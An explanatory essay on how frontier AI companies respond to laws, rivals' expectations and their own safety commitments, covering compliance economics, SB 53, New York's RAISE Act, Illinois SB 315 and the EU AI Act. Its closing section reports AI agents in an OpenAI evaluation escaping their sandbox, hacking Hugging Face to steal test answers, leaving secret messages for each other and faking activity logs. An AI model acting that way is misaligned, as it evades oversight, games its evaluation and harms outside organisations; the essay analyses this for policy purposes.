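# How AI companies respond to laws, rivals' expectations and their own commitments

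## Outside constraints, self-adopted obligations and what it means to be bound

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They operate under a growing number of rules. Legislatures passed some of them. Others exist only because rivals watch how a company behaves and treat it accordingly. Many more come from the companies themselves, which sign contracts, write charters, publish policies on dangerous capabilities and make promises to governments and the public.

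An *outside constraint* is a limit that others set on a company's conduct, either by law or by how they will treat the company in return. A *self-adopted obligation* is a limit that a company takes on through a contract, charter, policy or pledge. These terms describe only where a limit comes from, not whether anyone can act on a breach or whether the limit has any effect on the company.

### Who sets a rule and who can enforce it

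Whether a company chose a rule for itself or received it from outside does not determine whether the rule can be enforced. In an ordinary commercial contract, a developer freely agrees to supply a model to a customer, but the customer can go to court if the developer does not deliver. Rival companies may also expect certain conduct of one another. These expectations come from outside each company, but no court will hear a complaint when a company fails to meet them.

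The table sorts six kinds of rule by the two questions. A charter is a corporation's founding document, which sets its purpose and the powers of those who run it. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A pledge is a public promise that doesn't create a contract or name anyone entitled to enforce it.

| Rule | Who sets it | Who can enforce it |
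|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Regulators and courts |
| Norm of reciprocity | No one in particular; it rests on what rivals expect of each other | Rivals, by answering in kind |
| Contract | The company and the other party | The other party, in court |
| Charter | The company's founders and owners | Directors, owners or officials to whom the law gives that right |
| Safety framework | The company | No one, unless a law adds an enforcer |
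| Pledge | The company, sometimes at a government's request | No one, unless a law adds an enforcer |

The last two rows have attracted the most criticism. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several arrangements for governing AI and finds that the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories have the weakest institutional design. The laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards, interpret the results and can revise the commitments unilaterally. Some pledges also have an expiry condition. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

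A rule without an enforcer may still carry sanctions. A sanction is any loss that follows a breach, including lost business, staff or reputation as well as a fine or court order. The mere existence of a safety framework doesn't give employees the right to sue a company for ignoring it, but they can resign in response, and customers can go elsewhere.

The party that writes a rule also doesn't have to be the one that enforces it. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how governments should police business, proposes a scheme called enforced self-regulation that deliberately separates the two roles. Each firm must write its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firm fails to. Under such a scheme, an AI company would still write its own safety framework, but a regulator could enforce it if the company didn't.

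The norm of reciprocity is the shared expectation that others will return cooperation and punish defection in kind. Although nobody enacted it, it counts as an outside constraint because a company cannot exempt itself from it, just as it cannot exempt itself from a statute. Suppose two developers warn each other privately about security flaws in their models. If one stops, the other will probably stop too. The first company cannot prevent this by announcing that the norm no longer applies to it, because the other company decides whether to keep sharing warnings. A safety framework that a company adopts for itself is different because the company can withdraw it, though it may dislike the reaction.

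This can work even if the rivals don't think of reciprocity as a duty. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner distinguished reciprocity as a pattern of exchange, in which each side's favours depend on the other's, from reciprocity as a moral norm, the belief that one ought to repay a benefit. A developer whose managers reject the moral norm still has something to lose if its competitors' favours depend on its own. Repayment can also be hostile. *Reciprocity* (2008), an economic study, covers revenge and retaliation for deterrence as well as the exchange of favours.

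Retaliation can sometimes enforce an agreement when there is no higher authority to do so, as is often the case with treaties. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that the injured state can sustain a treaty by suspending its own cooperation, provided that this harms the violator at least as much as the violation benefited it. The punishment does not have to match the offence. The paper also reports an objection from scholars who doubt the value of enforcement, which is that retaliation by non-compliance is hard to aim and can hurt parties that complied while barely affecting the violator. An AI developer that responded to a rival's carelessness by dropping its own precautions would raise the same difficulty, since part of the harm would fall on the public.

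### Binding, compared with what?

Here, a constraint is *binding* when it makes a company do something it would not otherwise have done, whereas lawyers usually call a rule binding when it creates a legal duty. A statute might therefore not bind a company that already did what it requires, and an unwritten understanding between rivals might bind them both.

The definition depends on what would happen if the rule did not exist, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues faced the same problem with treaties. Several scholars had found that states generally comply with international agreements and that enforcement has played little part in this, and had concluded that enforcement is not very important. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to make. If they mostly choose treaties that require only modest changes to their plans, compliance will be high and punishment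 will be rare, but we can't infer from this what would happen under a more demanding treaty.

Downs and colleagues give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, so she also needs a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose measuring depth of cooperation, the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

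The problem is worse for self-adopted obligations. A state has to negotiate a treaty's difficulty with other states, whereas a company drafting its own policy can choose the level that suits it. A record of nine promises kept out of ten is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the promises were. Downs and colleagues suggest two baselines for judging this, conditions when the parties signed and a projection of the earlier trend, but concede that both are crude. For AI companies, the first would credit a rule with every improvement that was already on its way. The second requires data from several earlier years, which a young industry may not have.

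Neither compliance nor breach reliably shows whether a commitment has bound a company. Suppose a developer promises to spend $100 million on safety research and spends $60 million, but would have spent only $20 million without the promise. It has broken its word, but the promise still bound it in part, because it spent $40 million more than it otherwise would have.

### The price of a breach and the price of the alternatives

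Economists have a standard account of when sanctions will make a difference. It goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Offenders, on this view, have the same basic motivation as everyone else and differ only in their benefits and costs. Applied to a company, the idea gives a simple condition. A company keeps a rule when

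*G < p × S + r*

Here *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule, *p* is its chance of being caught and punished, *S* is the penalty, and *r* is the loss of reputation and business.

The condition leaves *r* outside the multiplication because customers, staff and investors can react to a breach whether or not an authority punishes it. This is a simplification, since a breach that nobody hears about does no reputational harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead multiplies both the penalty and the reputational loss by the probability of detection and punishment. In its worked example, a company that handles personal data in India pays 10 crore rupees a year to comply (one crore is ten million). The maximum penalty is 250 crore, the reputational loss is 100 crore and the probability is 0.15. Defection then has an expected cost of 52.5 crore, so the company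 complies. It would comply at any probability above about 3 percent. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

That conclusion holds because the fine in the example is so large next to the cost of compliance, and a smaller fine reverses it. For a hypothetical developer, obeying a rule means delaying a release at a cost of 50 million dollars. Here *p* is 0.2 and *r* is 30 million dollars.

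- If the penalty is 1 million dollars, a breach costs 0.2 × 1 + 30 = 30.2 million dollars. Breaking the rule pays.
- If the penalty is 600 million dollars, a breach costs 0.2 × 600 + 30 = 150 million dollars. The company does better to accept the delay.

The break-even penalty is 100 million dollars. With the small fine, better detection would not deter a breach, because even certain punishment raises the cost of a breach only to 31 million dollars. Almost all of the deterrence in that version comes from reputation, so the statute adds hardly anything to the effect of a well-publicised pledge. Multiplying *r* by *p*, as the Indian example does, would lower the two totals to 6.2 million and 126 million dollars but would not change either conclusion.

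The outcome changes if the statute punishes the developer for departing from its own safety framework, but the developer may amend that framework whenever it likes. If an amendment costs 10 million dollars in staff time and bad press, the company will amend the framework, release on schedule and comply fully with the new text, so it never faces the 600 million dollar penalty. In Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, ratification addresses this weakness, because a firm that needs a public authority's approval to change its rules cannot escape them simply by redrafting them.

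A company that dislikes a rule can do more than obey or disobey it. If the rule is its own, it can rewrite it. If a legislature made the rule, the company can lobby for repeal or an exception, spend money on elections, or ask a court to strike the rule down. It can also move an activity elsewhere or keep a product out of a market, and the mere threat of doing so may persuade lawmakers. *Bribes, Lobbying and Development* makes a related distinction between bending a rule and changing it. A firm can bribe an official to overlook a violation or lobby the government to alter the law. The two are partial substitutes, but a change in the law is more permanent, while an official cannot credibly promise not to ask for another bribe. Even without bribery, a developer faces a similar choice between risking a breach every year and spending more once to remove the rule.

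Braithwaite's *Rewards and Regulation* (2002) gives some reason to expect companies to look for these exits. It argues that a firm in a competitive market responds to market incentives because it usually has no power to rig the market. Regulatory power, by contrast, mostly has no competitor, and firms are more likely to treat it as something to rig or a game to play.

The cheapest way to escape a rule limits the costs that the rule can impose on a developer. In the illustration, that limit is 150 million dollars as long as breach is the only alternative to compliance. Once the developer can rewrite the rule for 10 million, the limit falls to 10 million, however large the statutory fine. When an escape route might fail, its effective cost is its cost divided by its chance of success. A lobbying campaign that costs 5 million dollars and has a one-in-four chance of success is therefore worth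 trying against any burden above 20 million, and the company may well comply while it waits for the result.

The origin of a rule largely determines how a company can get out of it. A company can usually revise its own safety framework or pledge alone, but it needs the other party's consent to change a contract. It can influence a statute only through other people's votes or rulings, and a norm of reciprocity has no text to amend. Economists call a promise a *credible commitment* when others have reason to believe it because breaking it would leave the promisor worse off than keeping it. For a self-adopted obligation to be credible, quietly rewriting it must also leave the company worse off than keeping it.

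### Three awkward cases

When a company pledges to do something it had already planned, the pledge doesn't constrain it at first. If the plan doesn't change, a later report of full compliance shows only that the company did what it had planned. But the pledge can become binding later, for example if money runs short after two years and the company keeps the programme only because breaking the pledge would be embarrassing. Whether a rule binds a company therefore depends on the company's circumstances at the time.

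A rule may also have an exception that covers every case that arises. For example, a developer might adopt a policy of delaying any model with a certain dangerous capability unless a competitor has already released a comparable one. If a competitor always has, the developer never delays a model and never breaks the policy, so the policy does not bind its release decisions. It may still bind in a smaller way, for instance if it requires the developer to test the model and publish its reasons before using the exception, and the developer would not otherwise have done so. Readers can judge such a rule by checking which releases of recent years it would have changed.

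It is harder to tell whether a rule binds a company that complies from conviction. Suppose a developer's leaders run expensive safety tests because they think it would be wrong not to. If they would run the tests without any rule, the rule does not bind them, however faithfully they follow it. This is no criticism of the leaders, but it is useful to know because it means the tests depend on who is in charge.

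Other people comply because they believe one should obey the law. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on years of fieldwork with nursing-home inspectors, some of it in places where the authorities never prosecuted anybody. Managers there frequently agreed to costly changes. When asked why, they said "because it is the law" or that they agreed with the inspector about what was best for the residents. The rule clearly bound the managers who gave the first answer, since they would not have made the changes without it, even though *p × S* was close to zero. The cost condition therefore describes one way a rule can bind, but the definition of binding also covers others.

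### Why firms comply when breaking the rule would pay

In *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, Zaelke and Higdon (2021) divide explanations of compliance into two kinds. Under a logic of consequences, an actor weighs costs and benefits, while under a logic of appropriateness, it asks what someone in its position ought to do. Zaelke and Higdon think regulators get the best results by combining the two. The cost condition belongs only to the logic of consequences and is less precise than its source.

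The condition assumes that a company cares only about averages, so that a 20 percent chance of losing 600 million dollars weighs the same as a certain loss of 120 million. Becker did not assume this. He showed that people who like risk respond more to a rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and that the reverse holds for people who dislike risk. His evidence, on seven serious crimes in the United States, pointed to a larger effect for the chance of conviction. Companies may differ, and one that could not survive the 600 million dollar fine would presumably be more cautious than the condition predicts. Becker also included a variable for all other influences on offending, and mentioned law-abidingness due to education as something that could change it. Moral conviction thus has a place in his model, but the model takes it as given.

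In *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler (1990) compared an instrumental view, on which people respond to incentives and penalties, with a normative one, on which they follow what they regard as just. He concluded that people comply less because they fear punishment than because they believe legal authorities are legitimate and generally fair. In *Reducing corporate criminality*, Tyler (2014) extended the argument to business. He reports that deterrence effects, when they appear at all, are usually small. In research on American drug use, people's estimates of their chance of being caught and punished explained only about 5 percent of the variation in behaviour. Braithwaite and the political scientist Toni Makkai found no significant deterrence effect in a study of nursing-home executives.

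These findings are weaker evidence against the cost condition than they seem. Tyler himself notes that sanctions often fail because society spends too little on surveillance to make the risk credible, and that nobody knows how much fraud companies would commit if they faced no risk. The condition also predicts weak deterrence when *p* is tiny. Drug users and nursing homes are also quite unlike a handful of very large technology companies whose legal departments can estimate a fine in advance. The findings still support the weaker claim that perceived fairness explains some compliance, so a rule that developers regard as arbitrary may need heavier sanctions than one they think reasonable.

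Ayres and Braithwaite argue against treating the satisfaction of doing right as one more benefit in an economist's account of behavior. Their example is Smith, an academic whose American hosts pay for his flights. He could claim the fares as a deduction from the Australian tax office with little risk of discovery, but he does not. Calling his honesty self-interest because it might stem from his mother's praise when he was a child would stretch the term to include altruism, and it would then no longer explain anything. Likewise, if *r* included every scruple an executive might feel, no conduct could count against the condition.

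Still, *r* should probably be larger than financial losses alone would suggest. Braithwaite and the legal scholar Brent Fisse interviewed executives of large corporations that had been through publicity crises over alleged wrongdoing. Serious financial damage was not widespread, but the executives still cared deeply and regarded their own and their company's reputations as priceless. An estimate of *r* based only on lost sales would have missed most of what troubled them.

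A more serious problem is that the terms of the condition affect one another. Raising *S* ought to make compliance more likely, but Ayres and Braithwaite found that heavy reliance on punishment can also insult managers who see themselves as responsible. They also found that it encourages firms to share techniques of legal resistance and look for loopholes, which the state then tries to close with ever more specific rules. Their fieldwork does not support relying on goodwill either, because talk of social responsibility quite often had no responsible action behind it, and firms motivated by profit exploited regulators who only used persuasion. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve AI models on a purchasing task under an environmental regulation and reports that specifying a penalty can turn an obligation into a calculation that favours violation. Students of regulation worry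 about the same mechanism in companies, though software agents are a doubtful guide to how boardrooms behave.

Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators begin with persuasion, turn to penalties if a firm takes advantage of this, and relent when it cooperates again. Their enforcement pyramid has mild, frequently used measures at the bottom and severe, rarely used ones at the top. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes this as arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years. Under such a regime, neither *p* nor *S* is fixed. A developer with a good record faces a warning for a lapse that would bring a repeat offender a heavy fine, and a company thinking ahead would also have to count the harsher treatment it can expect next time.

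Some firms comply without any threat of enforcement, and Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate of how many from Chester Bowles, who ran the American price-control office during the Second World War. He reckoned that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 percent would obey as long as the threat to the evaders was credible. The figures are famous but rather unreliable. The Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism* traces the saying to a wartime ban on pleasure driving, which failed in part because police officers could not tell a leisurely outing from a visit to a sick relative. Bowles concluded that governments should avoid unenforceable laws. The article still accepts that firms vary in how far they comply. The percentages, however, are not a sound basis for forecasts about AI companies.

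The cost condition also treats a company as a single calculating person, though the people inside it differ. Zaelke and Higdon list studying the firm's internal workings among the work that remains to be done. Tyler (2005) compared two ways of getting employees to follow company rules, one that relies on sanctions and one that appeals to their own ethical judgment. In a frontier developer, the executive who weighs the cost of a delayed release and the researcher who runs the safety tests may be different people with different reasons for following the same document. A rule that the executive finds too costly to follow may still bind the researcher, and what the company does then depends on which of them decides.

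## Legislation that applies to frontier developers

Most legal duties specific to frontier developers come from three American states and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act is much broader, but one chapter covers companies that supply general-purpose models.

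Congress has not passed a comparable law. In *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam lists several bipartisan proposals for independent audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems, none of which had become law by late November 2026.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Distinctive feature | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million | Developers must publish and follow their own safety frameworks | In force |
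| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same companies | A state office oversees developers | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same companies | Independent auditors check developers every year | In force from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| AI Act (EU) | Suppliers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Fines rise with the company's revenue | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

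The operations in the second column are the individual calculations that computers perform while training a model. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so its extra duties apply to some models that the three states' laws don't cover.

### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

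Only large developers have to publish a safety framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does about such capabilities, whether it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. The company must comply with the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

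When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the act lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

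Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public has no right to see these reports, but from 2027 the office must produce an annual summary without company names.

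Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can sue their employer if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

New York's legislature first passed a bill rather different from California's. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the governor signed it on the understanding that the legislature would pass negotiated amendments, many of which brought the act into line with California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that the amended act requires large developers to publish a framework every year that also covers internal use, and all frontier developers to publish a report before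 releasing a model. The two laws differ mainly in supervision. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

SB 315, which the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026, imposes much the same duties and adds annual audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that whistleblower protections and a duty to file a disclosure with the state apply from 2027. The framework and audit requirements apply from 2028. As of December 2026, therefore, no state yet requires an American frontier developer to let an outsider audit it.

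All three states also planned for possible action by Congress. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), each lets developers meet certain state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard. In California, this applies to incident reporting. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and fails to meet it also violates the California act.

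### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The company must then also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

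The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these enforcement powers for four months, too short a time to judge how strictly it will use them.

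The Act's wording is general, so the Commission invited independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

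Meta must still comply with the Act after refusing to sign the Code, and must demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Commission has warned that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information. xAI accepted the Code's safety duties but rejected its chapters on transparency and copyright, though one might expect developers to resist safety duties most.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, as under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds. But the Code specifies more of the content. Signatories must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must also give the AI Office a report on each model, generally by the time they release it.

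### The penalties compared with revenue

The worked example in the previous section used penalties of $1 million and $600 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is the maximum penalty for one violation under SB 53, and $600 million is the maximum for an infringement of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

- 3 percent of $20 billion is $600 million, or about eleven days of revenue.
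- $1 million is 0.005 percent of $20 billion, or about 26 minutes of revenue.

New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so even a repeat offender with $20 billion in revenue would risk only 0.015 percent of it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 reduced its maximum from $10 million. That amount would have been 0.05 percent of the same developer's revenue. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces the codified text, which still has the lower maximum.

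For the smallest companies that SB 53 treats as large, with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of revenue. The penalty is an even smaller share of revenue for larger companies, but many of the smallest could also easily afford it.

SB 53's penalty limit applies to each violation, and a company could commit several. To reach the break-even penalty of $100 million in the earlier example, California would need to prove 100 separate violations, each severe enough for the maximum. The act does not explain how to count violations, so a court might treat one unsafe release as a single breach of the framework or as a separate breach for each safeguard the company skipped.

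These figures are maximum fines, and a regulator may impose far less. They also leave out other sanctions. A $20 billion company that had to withdraw its main model from the EU for two months might lose more in sales than it would in fines. In California, as in the small-fine version of the earlier example, most of the deterrence probably comes from the risk to a company's reputation.

### "Trust but verify"

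SB 53 lets each company design its safeguards and requires it to disclose them, while the state is supposed to check the company's claims. Its supporters describe the approach as "trust but verify", a phrase from an expert report the governor of California commissioned before the act passed. The fullest defence of the approach is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Ziosi and twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute.

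Their argument begins with what they call an evidence dilemma. Legislators who respond to AI too early may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. Companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so a law that makes them write down their practices and publish the evidence behind them produces material for better rules later, and it does little harm if the first version proves wrong. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, reaches a similar conclusion after comparing the three state laws. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

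California's legislature gave a more practical reason, finding that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Standardising an existing practice is easier than writing new technical requirements.

The companies' expertise is a good reason to let them draft their own frameworks, but a weaker reason to let them do so without review. An official who could not design a test for dangerous biological knowledge might still notice that a company's framework doesn't include one. Governments can also hire experts: Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote it, has gone to Anthropic, so the state is competing with the companies for the same people.

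The main objection to SB 53 is that companies set the standards they are held to. The law requires a company to describe how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are sufficient. A company can comply by publishing a promise to run one modest test and then running it, while a rival that promises ten demanding tests has more commitments it could break. Since the Attorney General can penalise a large developer for departing from its framework, the cautious legal strategy is to promise less. The incentive is small because the maximum penalty is $1 million, but it would grow if California raised the penalty without also setting minimum standards.

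Risk assessments raise the same difficulty. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that a company has a reason to assess risks badly or not at all if it must report only when it has carried out an assessment and no rule sets minimum requirements for one. SB 53 seems to have this problem, because it requires companies to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use. The law limits the problem by requiring a company's framework to describe how it assesses these risks, but the company writes that description itself.

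The state's role was also limited at first. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue over false statements or missing documents. The act gives neither of them a special power to inspect a developer's premises, question its staff or test its models. A framework does not need anyone's approval before it takes effect. In this respect SB 53 falls short of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, which depends on such approval.

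More recent laws try to provide some of the missing verification. Under SB 315, independent auditors will confirm each year whether companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). This should make it harder for a company to publish an impressive framework and ignore it, but it doesn't strengthen a weak framework. If a framework calls for two days of testing, the auditor would check that the two days took place, but not whether the model needed two months.

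In September 2026 California enacted two laws on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' safety work. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, says that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to implement them sooner. It also describes a Massachusetts Senate bill that would go further than Illinois by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Testing a model can reveal dangers that the company's framework omits, so the Massachusetts approach comes closer to answering the main objection.

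Ziosi and her colleagues also consider SB 53 incomplete. They think California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their case for the act is much stronger if it is meant to gather evidence for later laws than if it is meant to limit dangerous conduct directly, because a company can comply fully while taking risks that most outsiders would reject.

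### What companies have done in response

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework written for the act and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a Frontier Governance Framework that its publisher designed expressly to fit the laws of all three states. The law firm sees this as a sign that the industry may be conforming to an emerging state standard. Developers evidently prefer to use one document for several states.

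A company with two documents, however, can put the commitments it is sure to keep in the framework that the Attorney General enforces and leave its more ambitious intentions in a voluntary policy. Having a separate compliance framework doesn't prove that Anthropic or any other company has done this, but readers should check whether a promise appears in the statutory document before assuming that the law enforces it.

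It is harder to show that the laws changed how companies build or test models. Downs and colleagues' point about treaties applies here, since California's legislature itself found that the major developers had frameworks before SB 53 existed. Much of the act required what those companies were already doing, though it may still bind them later. In July 2026, KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, had warned that many developers were quietly retreating from safety commitments. SB 53 doesn't prevent such a retreat, but it requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework. The developer also can't abandon the framework altogether, as it could have done in 2025.

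At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The act had been in force for more than seven months. She did not accuse any company of a particular breach, and she may know less than the agency that receives the confidential reports. Even so, the act is meant to produce evidence, and the chair of the responsible committee should have been able to tell whether companies were complying.

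The EU's effect is also hard to separate from what companies would have done anyway. By signing the Code in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed to prepare reports for a regulator that could not yet fine them. Some of that work overlapped with the reports they already published on new models. The clearest addition is that an authority now has a right to information that the companies used to share voluntarily, and the power to act on it.

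### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

The first large test of the incident rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of AI agents it had built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. Arnold and Llerena recount that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

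California did not require a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York and Illinois acts use the same definition:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
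4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack caused no physical injury and only limited financial damage, so it was not one of the first three kinds of incident. The agents had plainly escaped OpenAI's control, but under the act a loss of control is reportable only if it hurts someone. The Assembly's analysis shows that this was deliberate, as amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

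Arnold and Llerena discuss the fourth kind in detail. In July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might have used every available means of solving the task without hiding anything. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking inside a controlled environment and, as far as anyone knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

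The last condition was the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider this attack far from an event that injures dozens of people or causes a billion dollars of damage, and they add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of what it does. Their reading is reasonable, though the opposite one isn't absurd. The fourth category requires only increased risk, not actual harm. The act's list of catastrophic conduct also includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developers, and the agents did both on a small scale.

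At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Later that month METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and, in Mission Local's summary, faked parts of their activity logs. This is much better evidence of deception than Arnold and Llerena had in July. It does not settle the question of catastrophic risk, but it shows that the fourth category is awkward to apply, because a developer may need a long investigation to find out whether it had to file a report that is itself meant to prompt an investigation.

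The act's other duties did not fill the gap. A company must publish its risk summaries when it makes a model available to third parties, but one of the models in this attack was still internal. The confidential summaries of internal risk do cover unreleased models, but companies send them every few months, and they describe assessments rather than events. Even if the incident had been reportable, the state would have learned little, because a report need only contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use.

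Instead, the public depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate under conditions described by Mission Local. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged having noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover that incident either, or the cases in which Anthropic's and Meta's systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

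In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report any incident likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. An unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure could qualify. They accept that a wider definition would produce more reports, and suggest keeping most of them brief and giving companies more time when there is no emergency. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the definition and to investigate. The EU's Code of Practice already has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which does not require that anyone be hurt.

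A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended a narrower approach, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An agency that received reports of every minor breach could miss the important ones. But the rule could exclude stolen laptops and leaked passwords and still include an AI agent that breaks into another company without being told to.

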